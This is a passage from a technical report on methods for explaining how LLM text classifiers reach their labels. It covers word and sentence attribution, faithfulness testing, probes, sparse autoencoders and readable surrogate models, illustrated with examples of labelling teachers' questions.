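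But judging whether a proposed edit would change the label is easier than finding an edit that does. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, the results were weaker and mixed. They also point out that predicting the effect of a known edit has little practical value in itself, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result.

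## Tracing a label to words and sentences in the text

Deleting a word, the simplest edit to a text, can show how much that word contributed to the label. Suppose a classifier labels "Why did you write seven?" as pressing for reasoning with a probability of 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.30 when "why" is removed. The drop of 0.60 is one measure of the word's contribution. Attribution methods give every word or sentence a score of this kind. They calculate the scores from the classifier's outputs or weights, so they don't need the model to describe its own decision. The scores still need checking, because reasonable methods can disagree about the same word.

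### Removing one piece at a time

The deletion method, which researchers also call leave-one-out, repeats this step for each word:

contribution of a word = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the word)

Testing a 50-word text by deleting one word at a time takes 51 runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion. The user needs only the label's probability, not the model's weights. If a commercial service returns labels without probabilities, the user can run each version many times and count how often each label appears, which costs more.

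Deletion fails when either of two pieces of evidence is enough for the label. If a teacher says "Why did you write seven? Explain your thinking", either sentence may be enough on its own. Removing one leaves the other to support the label, so both score close to zero, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered.

Probabilities close to 1 can also hide how much a piece of text contributed to the label. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied models that, like Jev, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. In one illustration, a note about an emergency patient contains two signs of danger. Removing one of them greatly reduces the evidence for the label, lowering its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

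### Sharing the credit between sentences

Shapley values account for overlapping evidence by including the effects of deleting several parts of the text together. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the words or sentences of a text as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

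Suppose a model rates a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7, and an excerpt has two sentences, A and B. The model scores the excerpt 3 with neither sentence, 5 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 5 with both. The Shapley value of a sentence is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the sentences could be added.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
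| B, then A | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two values add up to 2, the difference between the score with both sentences and the score with neither. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full excerpt gives A a contribution of 1 and B a contribution of 0, which leaves half of that difference unexplained.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A teacher who wants to know what would happen without B should use the deletion result, which shows that the score would stay at 5. B gets a Shapley value of 0.5 because it would have raised the score if A had been absent, so that value doesn't mean that removing B would lower the score.

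For a text with n sentences, the Shapley value of sentence i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v is the model's score and the sum runs over every set S of the other sentences. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sentences in S arrive before i. Ten sentences have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion, so SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample. Delaunay used at most 512 subsets for each text.

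LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also works from many altered copies of a text. It deletes words at random, records the label's probability for each copy, and fits a linear formula that estimates this probability by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each word present. That amount is the word's score. Copies that keep more of the original text count for more in the fit.

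For the two-sentence excerpt, fitting a linear formula to all four versions with equal weight gives 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as the Shapley values. If the version with no sentences gets zero weight, the fit gives 1 and 0, the same as single deletion. LIME's weighting gives values between these two results. A common form of SHAP also fits a linear formula, but with weights that make the result approximate the Shapley values.

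All of this assumes that each version of a text has one score, but an LLM that samples its output may return different scores for the same text. *llmSHAP* (2025) analyses two remedies. A program can store the first result for each version and reuse it, which preserves the mathematical guarantees and saves runs but makes the model look more consistent than it is in use. Alternatively, it can run each version several times and average the results, which makes the scores vary less but no longer guarantees that they add up to the total.

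### Following the label back through the network

An LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods calculate how fast the label's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. This rate is called the gradient, and software can calculate it for all the tokens in one backward pass through the network. The calculation requires the model's weights, so gradient methods don't work on models that companies offer only through an online service.

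The plainest version, saliency, uses the size of the gradient as the token's score. Input × gradient also takes the embedding itself into account. Both can miss an important word when the model is already nearly certain, because a small nudge then hardly changes anything. Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a blank input and moving towards the real text in small steps:

attribution of a token = (its embedding − the blank embedding) × the average gradient along the way

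The result depends on the choice of blank input. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a classifier that judges whether medical studies are rigorous. The classifier gave a blank input of padding tokens an 11.7% chance of being a rigorous study, although 41.5% of the studies in the sample were rigorous. The attributions therefore explain how the classifier's output differs from a starting point that already leans towards "not rigorous". Zhou and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the importance of words that favour "rigorous".

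| Method | What the score measures | Access needed | Computation for M words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | Drop in the label's probability without the word | Outputs | M + 1 runs |
| LIME | The word's weight in a linear formula fitted to random deletions | Outputs | Often hundreds of runs |
| SHAP | The word's average contribution across subsets of the text | Outputs | 2^M runs if exact, often hundreds in practice |
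| Saliency, input × gradient | Sensitivity of the label's score to the word's embedding | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity added up along a path from a blank input | Weights | One pass in each direction per step, with 30 steps in Zhou and colleagues' study |

How long an explanation takes depends heavily on how the classifier answers. In Delaunay's tests, explaining one text with 512 altered versions took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models that return only probabilities. On Gemma4-8B, a small LLM, it took about 15 seconds when the model answered with a single token and 4 to 41 minutes when it wrote a structured answer or reasoned first. At 41 minutes each, explaining 300 teacher utterances from one lesson would take more than eight days.

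When a model reasons before it labels, a gradient method that starts from the label assigns some of the credit to words the model wrote itself. To trace the influence back to the teacher's question, a researcher has to calculate attributions for the reasoning too. Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise can accumulate when a method repeats the calculation for every token the model generates.

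The same calculation can be used to check a model's explanation of its own label. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares how much each word influenced the model's answer with how much it influenced the explanation. If "why" had a large influence on the label and almost none on the explanation, the explanation does not match what influenced the label. An earlier method used SHAP for this comparison and could handle only about 100 examples. Replacing SHAP with LIME made it possible to check tens of thousands, with some loss of precision.

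### Whether an attribution is faithful

Researchers usually test an attribution by deleting words from the text and measuring how far the label's probability falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highest-ranked words are deleted, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a lower value is better. These tests suit attribution methods that also work by deleting words.

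Delaunay's emergency notes show that a method can highlight sensible words and still do worse than others on this test. A program had written each note, so Delaunay knew which sentences contained the real medical signs. Single deletion found these sentences best, with 55% to 56% of its top words inside them, compared with 48% to 49% for SHAP and about 33% for a random choice. But when the model judged whether a patient needed immediate care, removing the top words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.38 for single deletion, 0.42 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. These results come from a model with only 0.8 billion weights, which labelled many of the notes wrongly.

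Two attribution methods can also do equally well in the test and still disagree. Zhou and colleagues applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the same classifier and the same 200 medical studies. Masking words in order of importance changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. Yet the correlation between the two methods' scores, over 80,901 tokens, was only 0.367. The two methods could therefore show a user quite different highlights, and the user would have no reason to prefer either.

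They also tried GPT-4o as an outside explainer. It chose which tokens of each study to mask, saw how the classifier's prediction changed, and then gave every token an importance score. It tested more masked versions than SHAP needed but scored only 0.025 to 0.029 on the same measure, and its importance scores barely correlated with those of the other two methods. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one might do better, but it is simpler to have ordinary software calculate the scores.

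#### Unnatural texts

Removing words can leave a text unlike any in the model's training data, so a change in the model's output may reflect the damage to the text as well as the loss of evidence. Some researchers instead replace words with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in position but adds a strange symbol. In one of Delaunay's tasks, the comprehensiveness of SHAP was 0.66 with deletion and 0.58 with placeholders, so the score depends partly on how words are removed.

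A gentler test switches off each word's embedding at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Huang and Chan found a flaw in this test. A method that gives generally higher scores keeps more words, so the model's output stays closer to the original simply because more text is left. They adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. With this adjustment, their own gradient method did well on comprehensiveness in their tests on open models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

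Deleting a word from a short question can also change what the teacher is asking for. Without "why", "Why did you write seven?" becomes "did you write seven?", which is a natural question but calls for a yes or no. The drop in probability doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the missing word and how much from the changed request.

### A test on teachers' feedback

Bueno and colleagues compared SHAP with evidence chosen by LLMs, using material close to the classroom examples in this report. They used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, cut into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback, which includes prompting students to think and building on their answers.

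The researchers trained eight older, smaller language models to score the text, using 4,775 of the segments. They also had nine LLMs score it, using a prompt with one example of each score. They used SHAP to rank the sentences by their contribution to the trained models' scores, and asked each LLM to list the ten most influential sentences. They then deleted the top ten sentences one by one and had the same model rescore the segment after each deletion.

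The two approaches picked mostly different sentences as evidence. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.085. For lists of ten, that means one or two shared sentences. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a segment of 100 sentences would share one on average. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.062, where 0 means no relationship.

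Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the LLMs' choices. Their results for individual models make the picture less clear.

| Model | Source of the ranking | Average error in points | Standard deviation of its scores | Average shift per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 large (trained) | SHAP | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.0049 |
| BERT large (trained) | SHAP | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.0329 |
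| Mistral Small (LLM) | Its own list | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.0033 |
| Qwen3 235B (LLM) | Its own list | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.0388 |
| The same guess every time | None | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The largest average shift came from an LLM's own list. The mean shift was about 0.018 across the trained models and 0.017 across the LLMs, so SHAP had almost no advantage in the raw figures. The shifts were also small. Removing all ten sentences on Qwen3 235B's lists changed its score by less than 0.4 of a point on average, although increases and decreases partly cancel out in these averages.

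Other comparisons support SHAP. The trained models gave nearly every segment a middling score, so even a small shift is large relative to the spread of their scores. The total shift after ten deletions was about 0.8 standard deviations for BERT large and 0.34 for Qwen3 235B. SHAP also put the sentences in a better order. For BERT large, the first deletion had the greatest effect and the tenth the least, as in a good ranking. For Qwen3 235B, the tenth deletion accounted for more than a third of the total.

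Bueno and colleagues calculated SHAP values only for the trained models, so they didn't apply both methods to the same scorer, as a fair comparison would require. They did, however, test each group of models on the other group's lists of sentences. Deleting the LLMs' sentences affected the trained models much less than deleting the SHAP sentences, but SHAP had the advantage of having been calculated on those models. When the SHAP sentences were deleted for the LLMs, removing the top one often caused an immediate jump in an LLM's score, and further deletions added little. This is better evidence for SHAP, because those lists were produced without the LLMs.

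Another difficulty is that the prompt for the lists told the LLM that an expert had given the score, when a model had. It then asked which sentences had most influenced the score. An LLM that followed these instructions would look for sentences that an expert would find important, so its list would be a judgment about plausibility and may be a poor guide to its own scoring.

The trained models also predict ratings little better than a constant guess. Guessing the median rating for every segment gives an average error of 0.96 points, the same as the best trained model, whose squared error was only slightly lower (1.31 against 1.35). SHAP can be faithful to such a model, but we learn little about good feedback from the sentences it finds. If a model gave every segment the same score, every sentence would have a Shapley value of zero, which would be a completely faithful explanation of a model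 that can't tell good feedback from bad.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws, namely that the sentences SHAP identified mattered more to the small trained models than the sentences the LLMs listed. It leaves open whether SHAP would explain an LLM classifier better than the LLM's own choice of evidence. Bueno and colleagues also point out that deleting sentences disrupts a conversation in ways that may affect LLMs more.

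### Comparing the model's chosen evidence with other evidence

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) applied both approaches to the same four open LLMs. They asked each model to label texts and then pick out the words that supported the label. These extractive rationales are easier to test than free-text explanations because a researcher can mask the chosen words. Brandl and Eberle compared the rationales with words that people had marked and with attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the label's score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens.

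On English film reviews, the words chosen by three of the four models agreed with people's choices at between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The attributions agreed with people's choices only slightly or not at all, which made them much less plausible than the models' words. Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by masking the words from each source and measuring the change in the label's probability. People's words, the models' words and the attributions did about equally well overall.

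They also examined news articles for signs of forced labour, giving the model a definition of each sign. Agreement with people was between 0.24 and 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, but only 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability. Violence has obvious keywords, whereas the evidence for abuse of vulnerability, like that for pressing for reasoning, may be spread over ordinary words such as "workers" and "children", so people and models are less likely to choose the same ones.

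The tokens with the highest scores were often in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of the category, rather than in the text to be classified. This helps to explain why masking the attributed words had limited effects. Because the label depends on the whole prompt, a display that highlights only the teacher's words can leave out the largest influence on the label.

Without a limit on length, the models' rationales included about 80% of the words in a film review, whereas people had marked about 30%. Masking 80% of a text will change most labels regardless of which words the model used, so Brandl and Eberle asked the models for no more words than people had marked.

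#### An early result in favour of attribution

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Bueno and colleagues, using small models that are now old. On two of their three tasks, masking the words that the models had picked rarely changed the label. In several cases, even masking the entire input rarely changed it, because the models gave most texts the same label. No explanation based on the words of the text can pass a deletion test when the text has so little influence on the label.

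After Fayyaz and colleagues trained the models on the tasks, the words picked by the best attribution method changed more labels than the words the models picked themselves in every comparison. For Mistral 7B on one task, the attribution method's words changed 50% of labels and the model's changed 16%. But results before training were mixed on the third task, which the models could already do. The words Llama 3 8B picked changed 37% of its labels, while the best attribution method's changed 29%. The advantage of attribution was clearest in models trained on the task, and an LLM classifier working from a prompt has no such training.

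#### Supporting and contradicting words

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared an LLM's free-text explanations with evidence from simpler classifiers. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers on word counts and used their readable weights to find the words in each text that counted for or against a label. Patil then checked how many of these words DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its explanations.

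For news articles, the explanations of correct labels mentioned 53% of the top five supporting words and 15% of the top five contradicting words. For wrong labels, the figures were 47% and 25%. The other two datasets had the same pattern. Patil concludes that the explanations are related to the evidence in the text and are not merely invented.

That seems right, but the pattern may be less surprising than it looks. Patil's detailed method defines support relative to the simple classifier's label, although other passages suggest the LLM's label. Under the first definition, if the simple classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, a word that supports DeepSeek-R1's label will count as contradicting. An explanation that merely justifies DeepSeek-R1's label would then mention more "contradicting" words whenever that label is wrong.

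A model's explanation may also mention a word that the model didn't need. When Patil removed the top supporting words from the news articles, DeepSeek-R1 was still right 84.8% of the time, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Removing the contradicting words raised its accuracy to 87.7%. The articles evidently contained enough other evidence for the model to classify them without the words that the simple classifier relied on most. Since those words came from an outside classifier, overlap with them can show that an explanation refers to useful evidence, but it can't show that the explanation is faithful.

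### What a highlighted word leaves open

A high attribution score for "why" doesn't show whether the model followed the keyword rule, which looks only for that word, or read it as a request for the student to justify an answer. Deleting "why" from "Why did you write seven?" gives the same result in both cases.

| Question | Would the keyword rule apply the label? | Would a rule based on the teacher's purpose? |
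|---|---|---|
| "Why did you write seven?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Did you write seven?" | No | No |
| "What made you write seven?" | No | Yes |
| "Why is the door open?" | Yes | No |

The two rules give different labels only on the last two questions. Deleting text from the original question can't produce either of them, so someone has to write new questions. More precise scores don't help, because both rules depend on the word "why" in the original question.

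A researcher can learn more by adding up attributions over many texts, but this has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues did this for their medical classifier and found that words such as "randomized", "blind", "cohort" and "pilot" had the most influence. These words fit the criteria that human reviewers use, so the classifier apparently relies on relevant features of the studies. But the list doesn't show how the classifier would label a paper that mentions "randomized" only to say that the study was not randomized.

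Attribution is more informative about parts of the text that should affect the label but don't, such as the talk before a question. If removing or replacing the student's earlier lines never changes the label, even in lessons where the teacher is clearly asking about the date at the top of the board, the classifier is not using the context that the construct requires. A teacher could learn this from a few dozen deletions, but probably not from an explanation that describes the teacher's purpose.

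## Reading internal activations and building readable substitutes

Deleting words doesn't reveal the rule a classifier follows. To get closer to it, researchers have examined what the network computes from the words, or trained a simpler model to do the labelling and read that model's rules instead.

### Linear probes

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, the token's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a category from these numbers, without changing the LLM. It usually works like the spam filter with readable weights, but with activations in place of word counts:

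score for a category = constant + (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

The probe predicts the category with the highest score. If its predictions are accurate on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the category.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, applied this method to Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational objectives into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They took 1,128 questions, 188 for each level, from two collections that already had Bloom labels, one of computer science students' queries and one of multiple-choice questions. They ran each question through four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights and recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole question. They then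 trained a separate probe for each layer.

Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The probes reached 90% accuracy at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and in a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy stayed high in later layers. Most errors confused neighbouring levels such as analyse and evaluate, which people also find hard to separate. The main exception was confusion between apply and create, perhaps because questions at both levels are often phrased as instructions.

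The verb in an exam question often indicates its level, such as "define" for remember and "design" for create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. Classifiers using weighted word counts were 73% accurate, and those using sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence as a list of numbers, were 62% accurate. Question length did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.053). They conclude that surface wording does not fully explain the probes' success.

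The comparison supports that conclusion only for the kinds of wording these two classifiers could detect. A word-count classifier has fewer than a thousand questions from which to learn that "devise" and "design" call for similar work, whereas an LLM has already learned this from its training text. The probe could therefore beat the word counts just by recognizing similar verbs. Its 90% score after two layers fits that explanation at least as well as an abstract representation of cognitive demand. The researchers balanced the six levels but don't describe balancing the two collections within each level, so differences in style between the collections may have helped the probe. Training it on one collection and testing it on the other would show how much they helped.

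### Information the model has and information it uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's models processed the questions without having to label them, so there was no label for the Bloom information to influence. Even when a model is labelling, its later layers may not use what the probe found.

The usual next step is to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. This is better evidence, but it can mislead too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The network has three activations. In the version here, which adds classroom questions to the example, its score for "pressing for reasoning" is the second activation plus the third.

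| | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did you write seven?" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "What is 6 times 6?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "What is 6 times 6?" after the edit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could perfectly distinguish the two questions using the first activation, even though that activation doesn't affect the score. A researcher might believe that the model represents the construct as an equal mixture of the first and second activations, and test this by copying the mixture from the "why" question to the multiplication question. This adds 1 to each activation and raises the score from 0 to 1. The score rises because the edit switches on the second activation, which is zero for both original questions. The "why" question gets its score from the third activation, which the edit doesn't change, so the result doesn't show that the mixture caused the original label.

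The intervention shows that this change to the activations can change the label. Establishing that the model normally reaches the label this way takes further tests, such as editing each part separately, comparing the effect with that of random edits of the same size, and using activation values that occur naturally. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same label.

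Raimondi and Gabbrielli tried an intervention on one model. They took the average activations for "create" questions, subtracted the average for another level, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was processing a question:

new activations = old activations + strength × (average for "create" − average for the other level)

The probe then predicted a level about 1 to 1.5 steps higher on average. Since the probe also measured the effect, this mainly shows that the edit moved the activations in a direction the probe responds to. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish a causal role, and they also looked at what the model wrote. In one example, a moderate edit at layer 5 changed a passage about histograms and bar graphs into one about interpreting data. The same edit at layer 20 produced repeated words such as "graph graph".

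An LLM classifier allows a more direct test. The researcher asks the model to label a question, edits the model's activations, and checks whether the label changes. The label is what needs explaining, and checking it requires no judgement about the style of the model's writing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a category for which the researcher already has labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder starts without categories. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an LLM's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

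activations ≈ constant + z₁ × entry 1 + z₂ × entry 2 + … + zₘ × entry m

Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. They call each entry a feature, and its z value measures how strongly it is active. To find out what a feature responds to, they look at texts in which it is active, and then they name it.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that does this for text classifiers. One example is a feature that is active on sports statistics, in a model that sorts news articles by topic. A user can read passages that activate the feature, type in new passages, and see how the model's probability for each topic varies with the feature. Unlike highlighting words in one article, this lets the user check what else activates the feature.

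Results on classification tasks have been mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a common test that uses 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, the researcher ranks the features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top few, and trains a logistic regression on them. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study found that classifiers built on such features beat those built on the last token's ordinary activations, but another found that much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the ordinary classifier could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the category is known in advance.

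These tests also use labels to select the relevant features, although the autoencoder learns its features without them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features with a different statistic, the mutual information between a feature's activity and the correct label.

In one experiment in the survey, researchers amplified features linked to sentiment while Gemma 2 2B, a small model, labelled sentences from film reviews. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. The features could evidently affect the labels, which a probe alone would not have shown, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt.

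#### Naming a feature

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and consider it weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature. Better evidence comes from using the name to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including near misses. For example, a researcher who names a feature "asks for the student's thinking" should at least test it on "What made you write seven?", which should activate it, and "Why is the door open?", which should not.

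Even a feature name that passes testing may fit several unrelated features equally well. The autoencoder can also split one concept among several features, or a specialized feature can replace a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for questions about written work might represent the request for reasons in "What made you write seven?" while the general "asks for reasons" feature stays inactive. Someone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the request.

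The names given to a model's internal features are often unreliable. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, had an LLM describe 20,000 features from each of three layers of Qwen3-8B, then tested whether another LLM could use the descriptions to detect when the features were active. In each layer, about a quarter of the descriptions failed to score above 80%. The work cost about $1,000. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls naming the slowest and least reliable stage of the process.

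A plausible name is also weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. The survey cites experiments in which, in several settings, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

### Asking about activations in plain language

Karvonen and colleagues trained an LLM, called an activation oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, without using a dictionary. Its training included yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. They tested it on seven others, giving it the activations from a single token and asking questions such as whether a headline was about China or a sentence was in English. The trained oracles did better than untrained versions, which performed close to chance, but the trained oracles often guessed wrongly without expressing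 doubt.

A correct answer may reflect only what the text said. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method of this kind on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 64% correct, the same as when the model read the text and the question. With a Ministral model, it averaged 61%, compared with 68% from the text alone. If a teacher can get the same answer by giving the lesson to a second LLM, the activations have added nothing to the explanation.

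This doesn't apply to every such method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that activations from differently tuned versions of a model produced different descriptions of the same text, so the text can't have been the only source. The descriptions may still not be precise enough. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a network to score how well accounts matched a set of activations. In all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations, the account produced from those activations scored higher. Against an account that differed from it by one false claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These were not classification tasks, but two accounts of a classifier's label can also differ by a single claim, as do "the model reacted to the word 'why'" and "the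 model reacted to a request for the student's thinking".

The wording of the question raises a further problem. Asking an oracle "Is the teacher pressing for reasoning?" introduces a second LLM, which relies on its own everyday understanding of the phrase and has no more of a definition than the first model had.

### Surrogates that imitate the labels

Researchers can build a readable substitute for an LLM instead of looking inside it. Three kinds of substitute differ in what they learn from and what their explanations describe.

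| Substitute | Built from | Output | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Texts and the LLM's labels for them | A label with the surrogate's reasons | The surrogate, and the LLM only where the two work alike |
| Concept bottleneck | A set of intermediate questions about each text | Answers, and a label calculated from them | The step from the answers to the label |
| Rule learner trained with LLM help | Labelled texts and material written by an LLM | A label with the rules that voted for it | The rule learner |

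*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a surrogate that explains an LLM's labels by comparing sentences with typical examples, or prototypes. ProtoSurE needs texts and the LLM's labels, but no correct labels. It also uses attribution scores for the LLM, so words that influenced the LLM count for more.

To create the prototypes, the method converts every sentence in the training texts into a list of numbers and groups similar sentences. The centre of each group becomes a prototype, and training then adjusts the prototypes so that the surrogate's labels match the LLM's more closely. Two smaller terms in the training objective encourage each prototype to resemble at least one real sentence and to differ from the other prototypes. For display, the method pairs each prototype with the closest training sentence.

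When a new text arrives, the surrogate measures how similar each sentence is to each prototype and multiplies the similarity by the prototype's weight for each label. Wei and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence hotel review, showing only the most important prototype for each sentence:

| Sentence about | Prototype | Similarity × weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
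| A spotless room and comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 × 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 × 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 × 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total for "positive" is 2.02, against 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate labels the review positive. Anyone can follow the arithmetic from the similarities to the label, but the similarities come from a neural network that is no easier to read.

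Across four open LLMs and four datasets, the surrogate gave the same label as the LLM 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement reached 98.6% for one model on hotel reviews but fell to 70.2% for another on DBPedia, a dataset for sorting descriptions of things into categories. For Llama 3.1 8B on hotel reviews, 128 examples were enough for 96.5% agreement, and 1,024 raised it to 98.4%.

Wei and colleagues also used six tests based on sentence importance, such as removing the sentences ProtoSurE ranked highest and measuring the effect on the LLM. On average, ProtoSurE did better than SHAP and three other attribution methods on all six tests, though not in every comparison. The differences were very small for GPT-4o-mini. Removing the sentences ProtoSurE ranked highest lowered the model's score by 0.005, and removing the sentences the model itself chose lowered it by 0.004.

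These tests support the ranking of sentences, but they don't show that the LLM relies on anything like "Cleanliness" or "Service". Wei and colleagues illustrate the explanations' readability with examples, not a user study. The design also fits some constructs badly, because the surrogate adds up the contributions of separate sentences and can't represent an LLM for which a sentence's effect depends on the one before. For example, "Why did you write seven?" will contribute nearly the same amount whether the student has just solved an equation or written the date.

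#### When 95% agreement is not enough

High agreement can also hide failures on the texts that most need explaining. Suppose an LLM has labelled 1,000 teacher questions as pressing for reasoning or pressing for accuracy. Of these, 950 are clear, like "What is 6 times 6?", and the surrogate matches the LLM on all of them. The other 50 resemble "How did you solve it?" The LLM labels these as pressing for accuracy, but the surrogate labels them as pressing for reasoning because they are closest to its prototype "How did you know?"

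| | Questions | Surrogate agrees with the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 950 | 950 (100%) |
| Borderline | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |

Teachers have little reason to ask about the clear questions. If a teacher queries 40 labels and 30 of them are borderline, the surrogate will match the LLM's label on only 10. For the other 30, it offers a readable explanation of a label the LLM did not give. Training does little to prevent this, because errors on 50 questions out of 1,000 only slightly change the average that training optimizes.

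A program can catch these cases by comparing the surrogate's label with the LLM's and withholding the explanation when they differ. The teacher then avoids a wrong explanation but gets none for most of the disputed labels. Measuring agreement separately on borderline texts would at least reveal this problem in advance, and disagreement between LLMs can help to find such texts. Even when the labels match, the surrogate and the LLM may have reached them for different reasons.

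Some surrogates model an LLM's overall performance rather than explain its individual labels. Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, fitted an economic model of decision-making to the hate-speech labels of four commercial LLMs. Its parameters represent how difficult it is for an LLM to process information and how sensitive the LLM is to noise in the text. The fitted model closely predicted how well the LLMs performed at different noise levels. This could help someone choose an LLM for messy online posts, but it doesn't show what kind of content any of the four labels as hate speech.

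### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits the labelling into two steps. The first step answers a fixed set of named questions about the text, and the second calculates the label from the answers alone. A bottleneck for pressing for reasoning might use these questions:

- Is the exchange about mathematics?
- Has the student offered an answer or idea?
- Is the teacher asking for the thinking behind it?

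The label applies only if all three answers are yes. For "What is 6 times 6?", the answers might be yes, no and no. A teacher can see which answers kept the label from applying, correct any that are wrong, and know exactly how the label will change.

That guarantee depends on keeping the text out of the second step. If one prompt asks an LLM to answer the three questions and then choose a label, the LLM can still base the label on anything in the lesson. Its answers may or may not be faithful, like any other reasoning written before a label.

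The bottleneck loses accuracy partly because errors accumulate. If an LLM answers each of the three questions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three right for only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the cases that deserve the label, and miss the other 14%. The bottleneck also discards any evidence that its questions don't cover. But a single direct prompt may be less accurate than the three narrower questions, so only a test on labelled lessons can establish the net effect on accuracy.

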